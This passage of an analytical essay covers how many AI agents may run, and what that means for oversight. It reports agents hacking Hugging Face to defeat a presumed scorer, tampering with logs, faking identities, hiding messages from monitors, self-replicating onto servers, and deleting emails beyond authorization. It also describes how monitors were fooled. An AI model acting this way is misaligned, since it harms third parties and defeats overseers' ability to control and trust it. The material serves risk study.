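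A reassuring result would be harder to interpret than an alarming one, because an agent that recognised the experiment might accept every shutdown only until the tests were over. Testers could find out how serious this problem is by first trying the experiment on models whose aims are known. One team would train some models to have a lasting aim and conceal it, and train others without one. A second team would then test all the models without knowing which were which. If it missed half of the planted aims, a reassuring result for a new model would be very little evidence that the model had no lasting aim.

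## How many agents there could be, and what the number changes

If testers miss a hidden aim in one model, every copy of that model will have it. The damage would depend partly on how many copies were running, and Grace assumes a great many. Researchers estimate the number by dividing the computing capacity expected at some date by the capacity one agent needs.

### From memory chips to agents

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Economic impact of AI* that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, the most capable ones on the market. The same chips could run billions of agents using efficient open models, which anyone can download.

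Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, explain the method. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside a chip's processor, limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Epoch projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027, worked out how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips or their equivalents it would supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run:

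agents = (memory shipped / memory per chip) × agents per chip

One agent here means one continuously running session of a model.

The last term is the hardest to estimate. The chips have to hold the model and a working record of every session they serve. Suppose a rack of linked chips has 20,000 gigabytes of memory, the model takes up 1,000 and each session takes up 5. The rack would have room for 3,800 agents, or 1,900 if the sessions became twice as long. Speed also limits the number of agents, because sessions that share a processor slow one another down. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis therefore measures how many coding agents a system can serve at a speed users will accept. These agents often work with more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

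Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's figures from a benchmark of this kind, in which one GB300 could serve 57.5 agents, compared with 1.4 for the older H200. At the GB300's rate, a billion agents would need about 17 million chips and 16 gigawatts of electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, the world had about 1.5 million GB300s at the end of 2025. Those chips alone could have run about 86 million agents if they had done nothing else.

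The number of agents depends more on the choice of model than on any other input. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports 30 to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model. The same chips could run at least 30 times as many agents on the cheaper model, so the future number depends heavily on how much capability customers will give up for a lower price.

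All these figures are for the number of agents the hardware could support. The actual number could be far lower, because data centres may open late and companies also need chips to train new models. In a separate calculation of revenue, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers. If the same share applied to the population, 7 to 34 million frontier agents would be working for customers. At current prices they would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, but the leading developers would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if their revenue kept growing fivefold a year. Prices will probably fall, which would make more agents affordable, but Li and Bye leave open whether there will be enough work for them.

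The estimate could also be too low. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold between late 2025 and late 2026, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. If engineers keep finding ways to run more agents on each chip, benchmarks from 2026 will understate how many agents the same hardware can run in 2028.

### Estimates that count something else

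A year earlier, in October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated how many human workers OpenAI's models could match on the hardware the company then had. The models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make the models equal to 80 million workers. But models may need more tokens than people for the same job. On programming tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At that rate, OpenAI had the equivalent of 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

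Epoch combined the two methods to get a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's, gives about 100,000. The results differ so much that even the order of magnitude is uncertain. Epoch also warned that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million people, because the comparison covers only tasks that AI can already perform.

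Holden Karnofsky reached a much larger number in a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagined a system, built around 2036, that could do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it. As an illustration, if training takes 10³⁰ operations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, running a copy for a year takes about 3 × 10²¹ operations. The computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's own result was "several hundred million" copies, or 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

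His figure is close to the top of Epoch's 2026 range, but this is partly a coincidence. He estimated how many copies of a system with human-level abilities one developer could run, whereas Epoch estimated how many sessions of existing models the whole industry's new chips could support.

The technology consultancy IDC forecasts more than a billion agents in active use by 2029. IDC's *Agent Adoption* (2025) includes agents built into ordinary business software, and forecasts 217 billion actions a day, or about one per agent every six or seven minutes. It also forecasts 3.7 trillion "tokens/calls" a day. If these are mostly tokens, a billion agents would produce less than a fifth of the text that Epoch attributed to OpenAI alone in 2025. Most of IDC's agents would then be idle nearly all the time, and the forecast is no evidence about how many agents will be working at once.

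| Estimate | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026, frontier models | Sessions that chips shipped through 2027 could run at once | 33–171 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same, with a cheaper model | 1.9 billion |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Human workers equivalent to OpenAI's models, on tasks AI could do | 7 million |
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Copies of a future human-level system, each run for a year | Several hundred million |
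| IDC, 2025 | Agents in use in 2029, including mostly idle ones | Over 1 billion |

### Why hours are not output

An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as someone with a 40-hour job. So 33 to 171 million agents would work as many hours as about 139 to 718 million full-time workers, and 1.9 billion agents would work as many as about 8 billion. For comparison, the United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers.

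Counting hours may understate how much agents can do, because agents can work faster than people. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects powerful AI to absorb information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow software or the physical world may slow it down. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, projects that a leading company will be running about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. A million agents supply as many working hours as 4.2 million people, but at 50 times human speed they might do as much thinking as 210 million.

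Low-quality work offsets some of the advantage of having many agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Kelly Hong gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A larger number of agents can make up for this only where success is easy to recognise. If each attempt at a problem has a 2% chance of working and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one solution, but a client who can't tell the solutions from the failures gains very little.

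In a July 2026 report for Epoch, Phil Trammell argued that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work might hold back even millions of virtual researchers. If a tenth of a project has to happen one step after another, an unlimited number of agents can finish the project at most ten times faster. The number of agents therefore matters most for jobs that split into separate parts, such as translating a million documents or searching a million computers for a way in.

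### What counts as one agent

Epoch counts sessions, which is a better way to measure work than to count actors with different values. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that a few companies might each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs. He counts these as "basically 10 minds", because the copies of a model share its values. Amodei stresses that each copy can work independently on an unrelated task, which could be true of the same system.

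Suppose a company has three models, which a million sessions run on behalf of 50,000 customers. The right count depends on the question.

| Unit | Count | What the count is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Session | 1,000,000 | How much work gets done, and how much there is to supervise |
| Operator | 50,000 | How many sets of instructions the agents follow |
| Model | 3 | How many different sets of faults and lasting aims there are |

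If the copies had a lasting aim, its content would affect whether they acted as a single agent. Copies that all want more mathematics problems solved have no reason to care which of them solves them, so a million copies share one aim. But if each copy wants to keep itself running, each has a different aim, and they compete for the same chips. People testing for hidden aims should try to distinguish these cases, since the first kind of aim makes cooperation between copies much easier.

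Copies with conflicting aims may still cooperate because they think alike. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe an argument that some decision theorists have made about the prisoner's dilemma. An agent facing a near-copy of itself might reason that the copy will probably choose as it does, so cooperating is good evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Take the earlier payoffs for trade without courts, which were 3 each for honesty, 1 each for mutual cheating, and 5 against 0 for a lone cheat. If r is the probability that both make the same choice, the agent expects 3r from honesty and r + 5(1 − r) from cheating. Honesty is better when

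3r > 5 − 4r

or when r is above 5/7, about 71%. Other decision theorists reject this reasoning. They point out that the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, and that cheating pays more whatever the copy does. Nobody can therefore assume that copies will cooperate, but people can't rely on them to compete either.

### A fault in every copy

Hammond and colleagues observe that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will increasingly interact. One of the resulting risks they list is correlated failure, in which similar agents go wrong together.

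The average number of errors can hide this risk. Suppose a million agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a serious error on a given day. If the errors are independent, there will be about 100 a day, almost never more than 150, and insurers and repair teams can plan for them. But the errors could instead come from one shared fault triggered by a rare event, such as an unusual date or a malicious message that every agent reads. The average would still be 100 a day, but all million agents would fail on the same day about once every 27 years, with no errors in between. A hospital could not switch to another agent that day if the alternatives ran on the same model.

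An advantage of shared faults is that a developer who finds one can correct it in every copy at once. Shared faults are also easier to find if they show up often. Suppose people review a random 1% of agents' actions. They have a 1% chance of seeing any single harmful action, but if copies of a model have taken the same harmful action 500 times, they have a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one case. This kind of review would miss a fault that stays hidden until it matters.

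### More agents for each supervisor

The number of agents grows much faster than the amount of human attention available to supervise them. Hardly anyone will supervise agents full-time, but even if all 100 million US knowledge workers spent 40 hours a week doing so, each hour of their time would have to cover one to seven hours of work by Epoch's 33 to 171 million frontier agents. With 1.9 billion agents, it would have to cover about 80 hours, leaving 45 seconds of attention for each hour of an agent's work.

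Less attention might be enough if most work is harmless and people review only the important decisions. The experiment with planted commands gives some reason to doubt this, because testers caught fewer dangerous commands the longer they went on. Companies already use AI for much of the checking, as Anthropic does in Claude Code. With enough agents, this becomes almost unavoidable, and people then depend on some AI systems to report the faults of others.

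### Many owners with different goals

Even if every agent did exactly what its operator wanted, the results could be bad. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning agents with different people does not prevent conflict between those people's interests. Two agents might be dividing $100 for their owners, each with a plausible argument for getting $60. If neither gives way, there is no deal, although almost any division would have been better for both owners. Human negotiators have this problem too, but large numbers of agents could get into far more disputes in the same amount of time.

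Rules that look reasonable separately can also cause harm together. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million by reacting to each other. If one seller always matches its rival's price, and the rival always charges 27% more than the first seller, the price rises by 27% in every round, and a $100 book passes $24 million after 52 rounds. The Amazon mistake did no damage because nobody had to buy the book. In a market for electricity or shares, similar feedback could do great harm before anyone intervened, and it might be hard to decide which owner was responsible.

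### Which agents spread

Customers, by choosing some agents over others, will influence what the whole population is like. Hammond and colleagues call this a selection pressure and warn that competition can favour undesirable dispositions. Suppose 1% of agents are pushy negotiators that mislead the other side, and that operators earn more with them, so their numbers grow faster than those of honest agents by a fraction s each month. If x₀ is their share at the start and xₜ their share after t months, then

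xₜ / (1 − xₜ) = (x₀ / (1 − x₀)) × (1 + s)^t

The pushy agents become the majority in just under eight years if their advantage is 5% a month, and in about two years if it is 20%. This can happen even if no developer wants it and no agent wants to spread.

Selection can favour good behaviour just as well as bad. People have bred dogs to be friendly, and a customer whose own agent lies to them will replace it. The result depends on whom the bad behaviour harms. A shopper soon notices an agent that wastes the shopper's money, but may be pleased with one that wins refunds by inventing complaints, because the shop loses the money. Liability would help by making the operator pay for damage to others. Agents could also change much faster than dogs, since a company can replace all its agents in a day, and this would speed up the spread of both good and bad behaviour.

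### Collusion

When people want agents to compete, the danger is that they will cooperate. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted programs that adjusted their prices in response to competitors and other data. Hammond and colleagues cite an investigation that found adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with only two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with more than one. They think the programs had learned to collude, which they could have done without exchanging messages or understanding what a cartel is. The larger effect between two competitors fits that explanation, because an unspoken arrangement is easier to keep with fewer parties.

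Unlike these programs, language models can hide messages in ordinary text. In a 2024 study that Hammond and colleagues describe, one model had to pass a secret to another while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded without detection 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and the older GPT-2 not at all. These models are now old, and none had been trained specifically to do this. Their success rates were much higher when the sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Copies of one model share a great deal of background knowledge because they were trained on the same data.

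A possible defence is to have another program reword every message, keeping its meaning but removing any code hidden in the choice of words. Hammond and colleagues note that watermarks, hidden patterns that identify text as machine-written, survive such rewording surprisingly well. A secret code might survive it too. For prices, limiting sellers to widely spaced options is a cruder method that has shown some promise in research.

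### Agents that check other agents

One hopeful reply is that agents in a large population can also police one another. A bank's agents can look for fraud by a criminal's agents, and one company's agents can search another's software for flaws. Many proposals for AI safety rely on this idea, including those that have one model check another's work for faults. In Grace's own model, the chance of disaster is lower partly because agents with different bad goals would get in one another's way.

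Karnofsky considered a version of this reply, in which many companies and governments have AI and none can overpower the rest. He answered that this balance would not protect people if the AIs had different goals from theirs and were willing to coordinate against them. The outcome would then depend on how many AIs there were and what resources they had, compared with humans. His answer is correct if the AIs are willing to coordinate, but he assumes this for the sake of argument. Agents with different aims would have as much trouble trusting one another as people do, and some might do better by helping people stop the others.

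How much protection a second agent adds depends on how different it is from the first. Anthropic's automated check missed 11% of the planted commands. If a second check also missed 11%, and its mistakes were independent, both would miss only about 1.2%. In general, for two checks that each miss a fraction m, with a correlation of ρ between their mistakes,

P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If the two checks' errors had a correlation of 0.5, both checks would miss about 6%. If the second check were an exact copy of the first and made the same mistakes, both would miss 11%, and adding a thousand more copies would not lower that rate.

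Checks and balances therefore depend much more on the number of different models than on the number of agents. Using models from rival developers should help, but perhaps less than their separate ownership suggests, because their training data overlap. This overlap may be why Mazeika and colleagues found similar preferences across models. Researchers could measure how similar the models' blind spots are by giving the same planted commands to models from several companies and counting how many commands all of them miss.

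## What agents can do in the world, alone and together

A fault that every check misses does more damage if the agent can act without its operator. Ordinary agents rely on their operators for nearly everything: a bank card, a login, rented chips, and someone to restart the program when it crashes. An independent agent would need to get its own money, accounts and computing power. It would also need to keep running when someone wanted to stop it, and find people or machines to do what it could not. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows much more progress on some of these abilities than on others.

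### Money and accounts

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) considers AI systems that could pay for their own operation. Such an agent would have to earn money and reliably use it to buy computing power and access to software. Today's agents typically depend on a human operator for both.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of renting a chip that can run a capable small model at $1 to $2 an hour, so an agent would have to earn only $24 to $48 a day to keep running. Judging by its score on the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5.2 could presumably earn much more. But Anthropic controls access to the model and could cut off any agent that used it. Anthropic couldn't cut off an agent running its own copy of an open model, but the models that fit on one chip are weaker. The index also gives each agent a project to do, so it doesn't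 test whether an agent could find clients, pass an identity check and collect payment.

Agents can get accounts, at least for a while. Techdirt reports that OpenAI agents posed as the administrator of an old wiki they were using to exchange messages. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model's unsanctioned activities in tests included creating fake identities. The model carried out unsanctioned activities more often than two earlier OpenAI models, though the institute had switched off the filters that normally block such activities. In the attack on Hugging Face, the site rejected some agents as bots. Others used real people's credentials, which stopped working within days.

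### Computing power inside AI companies

An agent looking for computing power would find most of it at the companies that build agents, where many agents already work with broad permissions. METR, an evaluation group, examined this danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May and covered in its *Progress Report* (2026). The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared some private information about how they used them.

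The study's main concern was a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

The agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, as it is when rewriting a program or looking for security flaws. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, all of which a hidden deployment would need.

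METR also sent a researcher to work inside Anthropic for several weeks and play a misbehaving model. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but METR thinks they would have caught him almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes. Monitors can read a current model's equivalent of those notes, because the model has to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) adds that he found cloud jobs that no monitor covered, but that the best models were "comically bad at key parts of the process".

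This is reassuring about the models of early 2026 but much less so about later ones. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The companies' best protection also depends on models continuing to reason in text people can read.

### Self-replication

An agent that copied itself onto other people's computers would no longer depend on one company's chips, and nobody could stop it by switching off a single machine. To do this, it would have to break into a suitable computer, transfer a model and its harness, and get the copy working. Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence by instructing agents to carry it out and pointing them to a deliberately vulnerable server.

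| Model | Took full control of the server | Started a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

These percentages exclude runs in which a model refused. OpenAI's models improved too, from no successes with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4, though GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs. Breaking in was never the main difficulty for the Claude models. The older ones usually failed while moving the model or setting it up, and Opus 4.6 did both far more reliably.

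The Qwen models, which anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents installed a Qwen model instead of copying themselves, because their developers keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on their own systems. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to three others, each with a different weakness, in the United States, Finland and India. The spread took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt.

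Whether such an agent would keep spreading depends on how many suitable computers each copy could find. If a copy finds n of them before someone shuts it down, and successfully copies itself to a fraction p, the population grows when

n × p > 1

At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33%, each copy would have to find just over three suitable computers. Air and colleagues also tested a version in which each copy launches the next attack by itself. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 2 of 32 runs, and at that rate each copy would have to find more than 16 suitable computers.

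Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck to replication is probably finding servers that are both reachable and vulnerable, though they did not test this. Few servers on the internet have the necessary chips, and those that do usually have defences that the test servers lacked. The agents in the tests also did not have to find a server to attack. Time would be a smaller obstacle, since each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes and companies typically need 10 days to detect an intruder.

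They also tested only whether agents could replicate when told to. In the AI Security Institute's replication tests, which they cite, the success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but no model tried to replicate spontaneously. In another study they cite, more than half of the models tried to replicate when placed under operational pressure. The evidence gives more reason to worry about criminals releasing such an agent now than about one escaping by its own choice. To escape, a company's best model would first have to steal its own weights, and would then need far more hardware than a small Qwen model does.

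Even so, OpenAI's safety framework no longer makes a model's release depend on this ability, and Anthropic has removed it from the thresholds that trigger a higher level of safeguards.

### Keeping going and finding help

Agents also have to cope when their circumstances change. *OpenLife* (2026) reports on agents that researchers left to run in the open world. When conditions became harder, the agents changed strategy instead of stopping, for example by moving to platforms that suited them better. One agent had no memory of earlier sessions and relied on a diary it had left for itself. The researchers still decided how often the agents woke, and when they lengthened the time between sessions, this agent rewrote its self-description to include a greeting to "the next self who wakes up".

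Some jobs, such as signing a lease or replacing a broken chip, need a person. An agent could pay someone to help or deceive them into it. The agent that invented identities to win over a software maintainer tried deception. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the incident as "sustained action against real people". The incident shows that agents will involve people without permission, but not that agents can rely on those people. METR found that agents are weak at anticipating adversaries, which should make it harder for them to manipulate anyone who is suspicious. For work on computers, an agent can more easily enlist other agents, particularly if they run on the same model.

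### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. It meant to keep them isolated from one another. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the way the task requires, so many of the agents could not succeed honestly. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

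On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered a way to leave messages for other agents and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased OpenAI model known for its persistence, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also got round access restrictions and altered some of the records of their own actions.

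The agents divided up the work. One with a large computing budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the message board, and it sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Other agents coordinated the attack itself, and many specialised in one part of it. They agreed on who owned shared equipment and who could veto a change, and some began signing their messages after one accidentally posted under another's name. The agents often followed these arrangements sensibly, but one gave others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody answered.

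Some experiments could ruin an agent's own task while giving the others useful information. Recruiters looked for volunteers among agents that had little of their budget left. One volunteer tried something that might permanently crash its system. It never reported back, and within minutes the others were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment. Another agent, which still had a very large budget, hesitated, but the group persuaded it to end its run early. But an agent that had proposed one kind of experiment abandoned its own attempt because it judged the risk to its task too high.

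As the attack grew, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them took part in it. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. "However task impossible, peers doing it," one wrote. "We should continue." At least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious. Another would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to use. One agent asked the group whether to email a real researcher for access to some data, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulative.

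Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to. The attack subsided on 12 July, when many runs ended at the same moment, probably because an outside process stopped them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped that private data there would reveal how their answers would be scored. They did not need to steal the answers, because within hours of the first message they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task in the test. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers they had obtained by cheating.

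The agents attacked another company to get around such a check, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not using one. The agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

The investigators used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They found that 97 sought the scorer's code, information about it or direct access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%, though these two motives were hard to tell apart.

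The agents' belief in a scorer also explains most of the tampering with records. About 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries, and the ones investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents often discussed how to fool the scorer or evade automated security checks, but rarely how to hide from people. The same techniques could still have misled a human investigator, whatever the agents intended.

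### The limits of six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read that much themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that powered some of the agents they were investigating. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

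OpenAI also set important limits on the investigation. It chose the period Wijk and colleagues could examine, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from their report. They could not run experiments on the main model involved. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 in computing credits. In a footnote, they say their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and say OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where they mention it.

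The main facts seem secure despite these limits. The investigators traced a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them, and they estimate that the transcripts cover over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The findings on motive are less certain, because they rely on an AI's reading of what other AIs wrote. The finding that there was no sophisticated deception is even less certain, because the better an agent hid its actions, the less likely the investigators were to find them.

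The investigation also did not address some of the most important questions, such as how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse. Patel (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* that the investigation did not cover a later group of agents, which took over part of OpenAI's own systems.

### More than halfway to a takeover?

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, compares the attack with the typical known case of cheating six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test or opened a file of answers. She thinks the attack was, by comparison, "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" in its scale, the cooperation between agents, the ambition of their goals and their willingness to deceive.

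Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company within six months. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and draw newer, more capable models into the group. As the company handed over more of its work, the group might gain control of how the company built future AI. By then, governments and armies might depend on those systems too. She acknowledges that the agents in July were not trying hard to be stealthy or to plan that far ahead, but thinks they easily could have been if they had aimed to fool people.

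A narrower reading is that the agents were trying much too hard to complete an assigned task. Patel writes that OpenAI had trained a model to collaborate with other agents and to keep trying when a problem seemed impossible. The company then gave many agents problems that really were impossible and a way to find one another. Nearly everything the agents did was meant to help themselves or other agents pass the test. This reading fits the evidence on motive better and doesn't assume they had any aim beyond passing.

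The tool view has more trouble explaining why some agents gave up their own chance of passing. They did so partly because many of them thought the scorer would reject them anyway, so they had little to lose. But some shared discoveries and helped with other agents' tasks when this did nothing for their own, which comes close to showing the kind of lasting aim that would count against the tool view. However, all the tasks came from one test, and OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate. A trained habit of helping other agents would explain much of what they did.

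The sacrifices are also evidence against the common fear that agents mainly want to keep running, since an agent with that aim would not volunteer for an experiment that might end its run. If these agents had a lasting aim, it was more likely one that copies could share. That would make a single agent easier to switch off, but the agents would be less likely to compete with each other.

Cotra's "50%" is hard to assess because nobody knows how far agents would have to go to take over. The attack showed that agents could organise hundreds of others, work on joint projects for days and break into a company. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, notes that expert assessments and benchmarks had already suggested that the best models could carry out such an attack, so their hacking skill was the least surprising part. But the agents relied on OpenAI's computers and budget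 throughout, with no income or computing power of their own. Their group collapsed when their runs ended, and they had no evident plan for after the test.

That dependence offers limited reassurance, because a company can end every run and still face the same problem the next time it starts the model. OpenAI had already investigated agents' misuse of the same system on 5 July and wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, but new agents built another two days later. The attack therefore supports Cotra's concern about what agents can do together much better than it supports her expectation that they will seek lasting control.

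Researchers could test the narrower reading by recreating the conditions in a sealed simulation and telling some agents, truthfully, that no scorer would read their records, or that the test was over and their results no longer counted. If those agents stopped misbehaving, their misconduct probably depended on the task. If they kept gaining access and recruiting others, Cotra's reading would become much more convincing.

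### Handing over decisions

People could also lose control without any attack. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI could do all of this more cheaply, institutions could neglect people's interests and still thrive.

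Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would soon force it to negotiate. If automation reduced that share to 5%, and AI systems also did the work of its police and civil servants, the government could ignore the strike. People might still vote, but those in power would have lost one of their main reasons to respect the result.

Each step could seem sensible to those who took it. A company that kept people in charge of its prices or hiring might lose business to a faster rival, and a country that refused to automate its army might fear its neighbours. Changes in one area would encourage changes in others. Highly automated companies could use their profits to lobby for laws that favour them, and the media could shape what voters think of those laws. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could permanently lose influence this way even if no AI system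 ever sought power or disobeyed an order.

Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing all AI research by the end of 2028. AI companies would then, he says, have groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. People at these companies, who now act like managers of AI employees, would be more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, and would rely on AI-written explanations of what it was doing. This already happened on a small scale in the investigation at OpenAI, where three experts had to rely largely on another AI's summaries to learn what a thousand agents had done.

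The main objection is that people would notice they were losing influence and stop handing over decisions. If agents did what their operators wanted, people could ask them to warn of lost influence and help restore it. Delegating a decision is also different from losing control of it. Someone with a pension leaves the choice of shares to a fund manager and is no less free, because she can move her money elsewhere. People who owned the companies and kept their votes could remain in charge of an economy in which they did almost no work.

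This is a good answer for people who own a lot and can act alone. It is weaker for people whose influence comes mainly from their work, because a loyal agent cannot give them back a job that no employer needs done. It also does not solve the problem of competition, because even if every company's agents correctly warned that all the companies were handing over too much, each company might still be afraid to stop first. A treaty or a law could solve that, if people passed it while governments still depended on them.

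The objection also assumes that people can resume making decisions they have delegated to agents. That becomes harder when the staff who used to make those decisions have left, and when nobody can check the agents' work without other agents. A hospital could test its ability to do so by running a ward for a week without its agents, much as some hospitals practise working without computers. If the staff could manage, even slowly, the hospital would still have a real choice about what to delegate.

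## Whether agents do what their operators want

People could delegate work much more safely if agents reliably did what their operators wanted. Agents can fail to do so for at least four reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

If an office manager asks an agent to prepare the firm's quarterly accounts, the agent might misread the request and prepare the wrong quarter's. It might understand the request but exceed the manager's authorization by searching a colleague's mailbox for a missing invoice. It might serve someone else, such as the developer that trained it to refuse to hide income, or a criminal who hid instructions in a supplier's email. Or it might pursue an aim of its own and copy the firm's passwords to keep running after the job ends.

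The new-agents argument is mainly about agents with aims of their own, because such aims would give an agent a lasting reason to resist correction. An agent that misreads a request has no such reason. An agent that exceeds its authorization does so to complete its task, although it can do great harm in the process, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. An agent that serves a criminal makes an existing actor more powerful.

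The same action can have any of these causes. Even the agent that copied the passwords might have done so to prepare next quarter's accounts. Testers can tell the causes apart by changing the circumstances, as they can with an agent that blocks its own shutdown. For example, clearer instructions should stop the action if the agent misread the original ones, but may not if it is pursuing an aim of its own.

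### The email example and AuthorizationBench

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) imagine a woman called Emily who asks an agent to suggest which work emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages. She checks and finds that the deleted messages were only promotions.

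The agent did no damage here, so a safety test that checks only for damage would not detect a problem. Zhang and colleagues still count this as a failure, because Emily asked for suggestions and the agent made the decision for her. Summer Yue also wanted only suggestions, and she lost more than 200 emails. An operator who tolerates this behaviour while it is harmless is relying on the agent to judge well every time.

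Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench to measure how often agents overstep limits that the software does not enforce. Its 286 tasks are based on 44 real cases from news reports, online forums, legal documents and research. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the operator did not authorize. In one, the agent may consult a forum about a programming error but may not post there from the operator's account. The software lets the agent post anyway, but the agent can always finish the task without posting.

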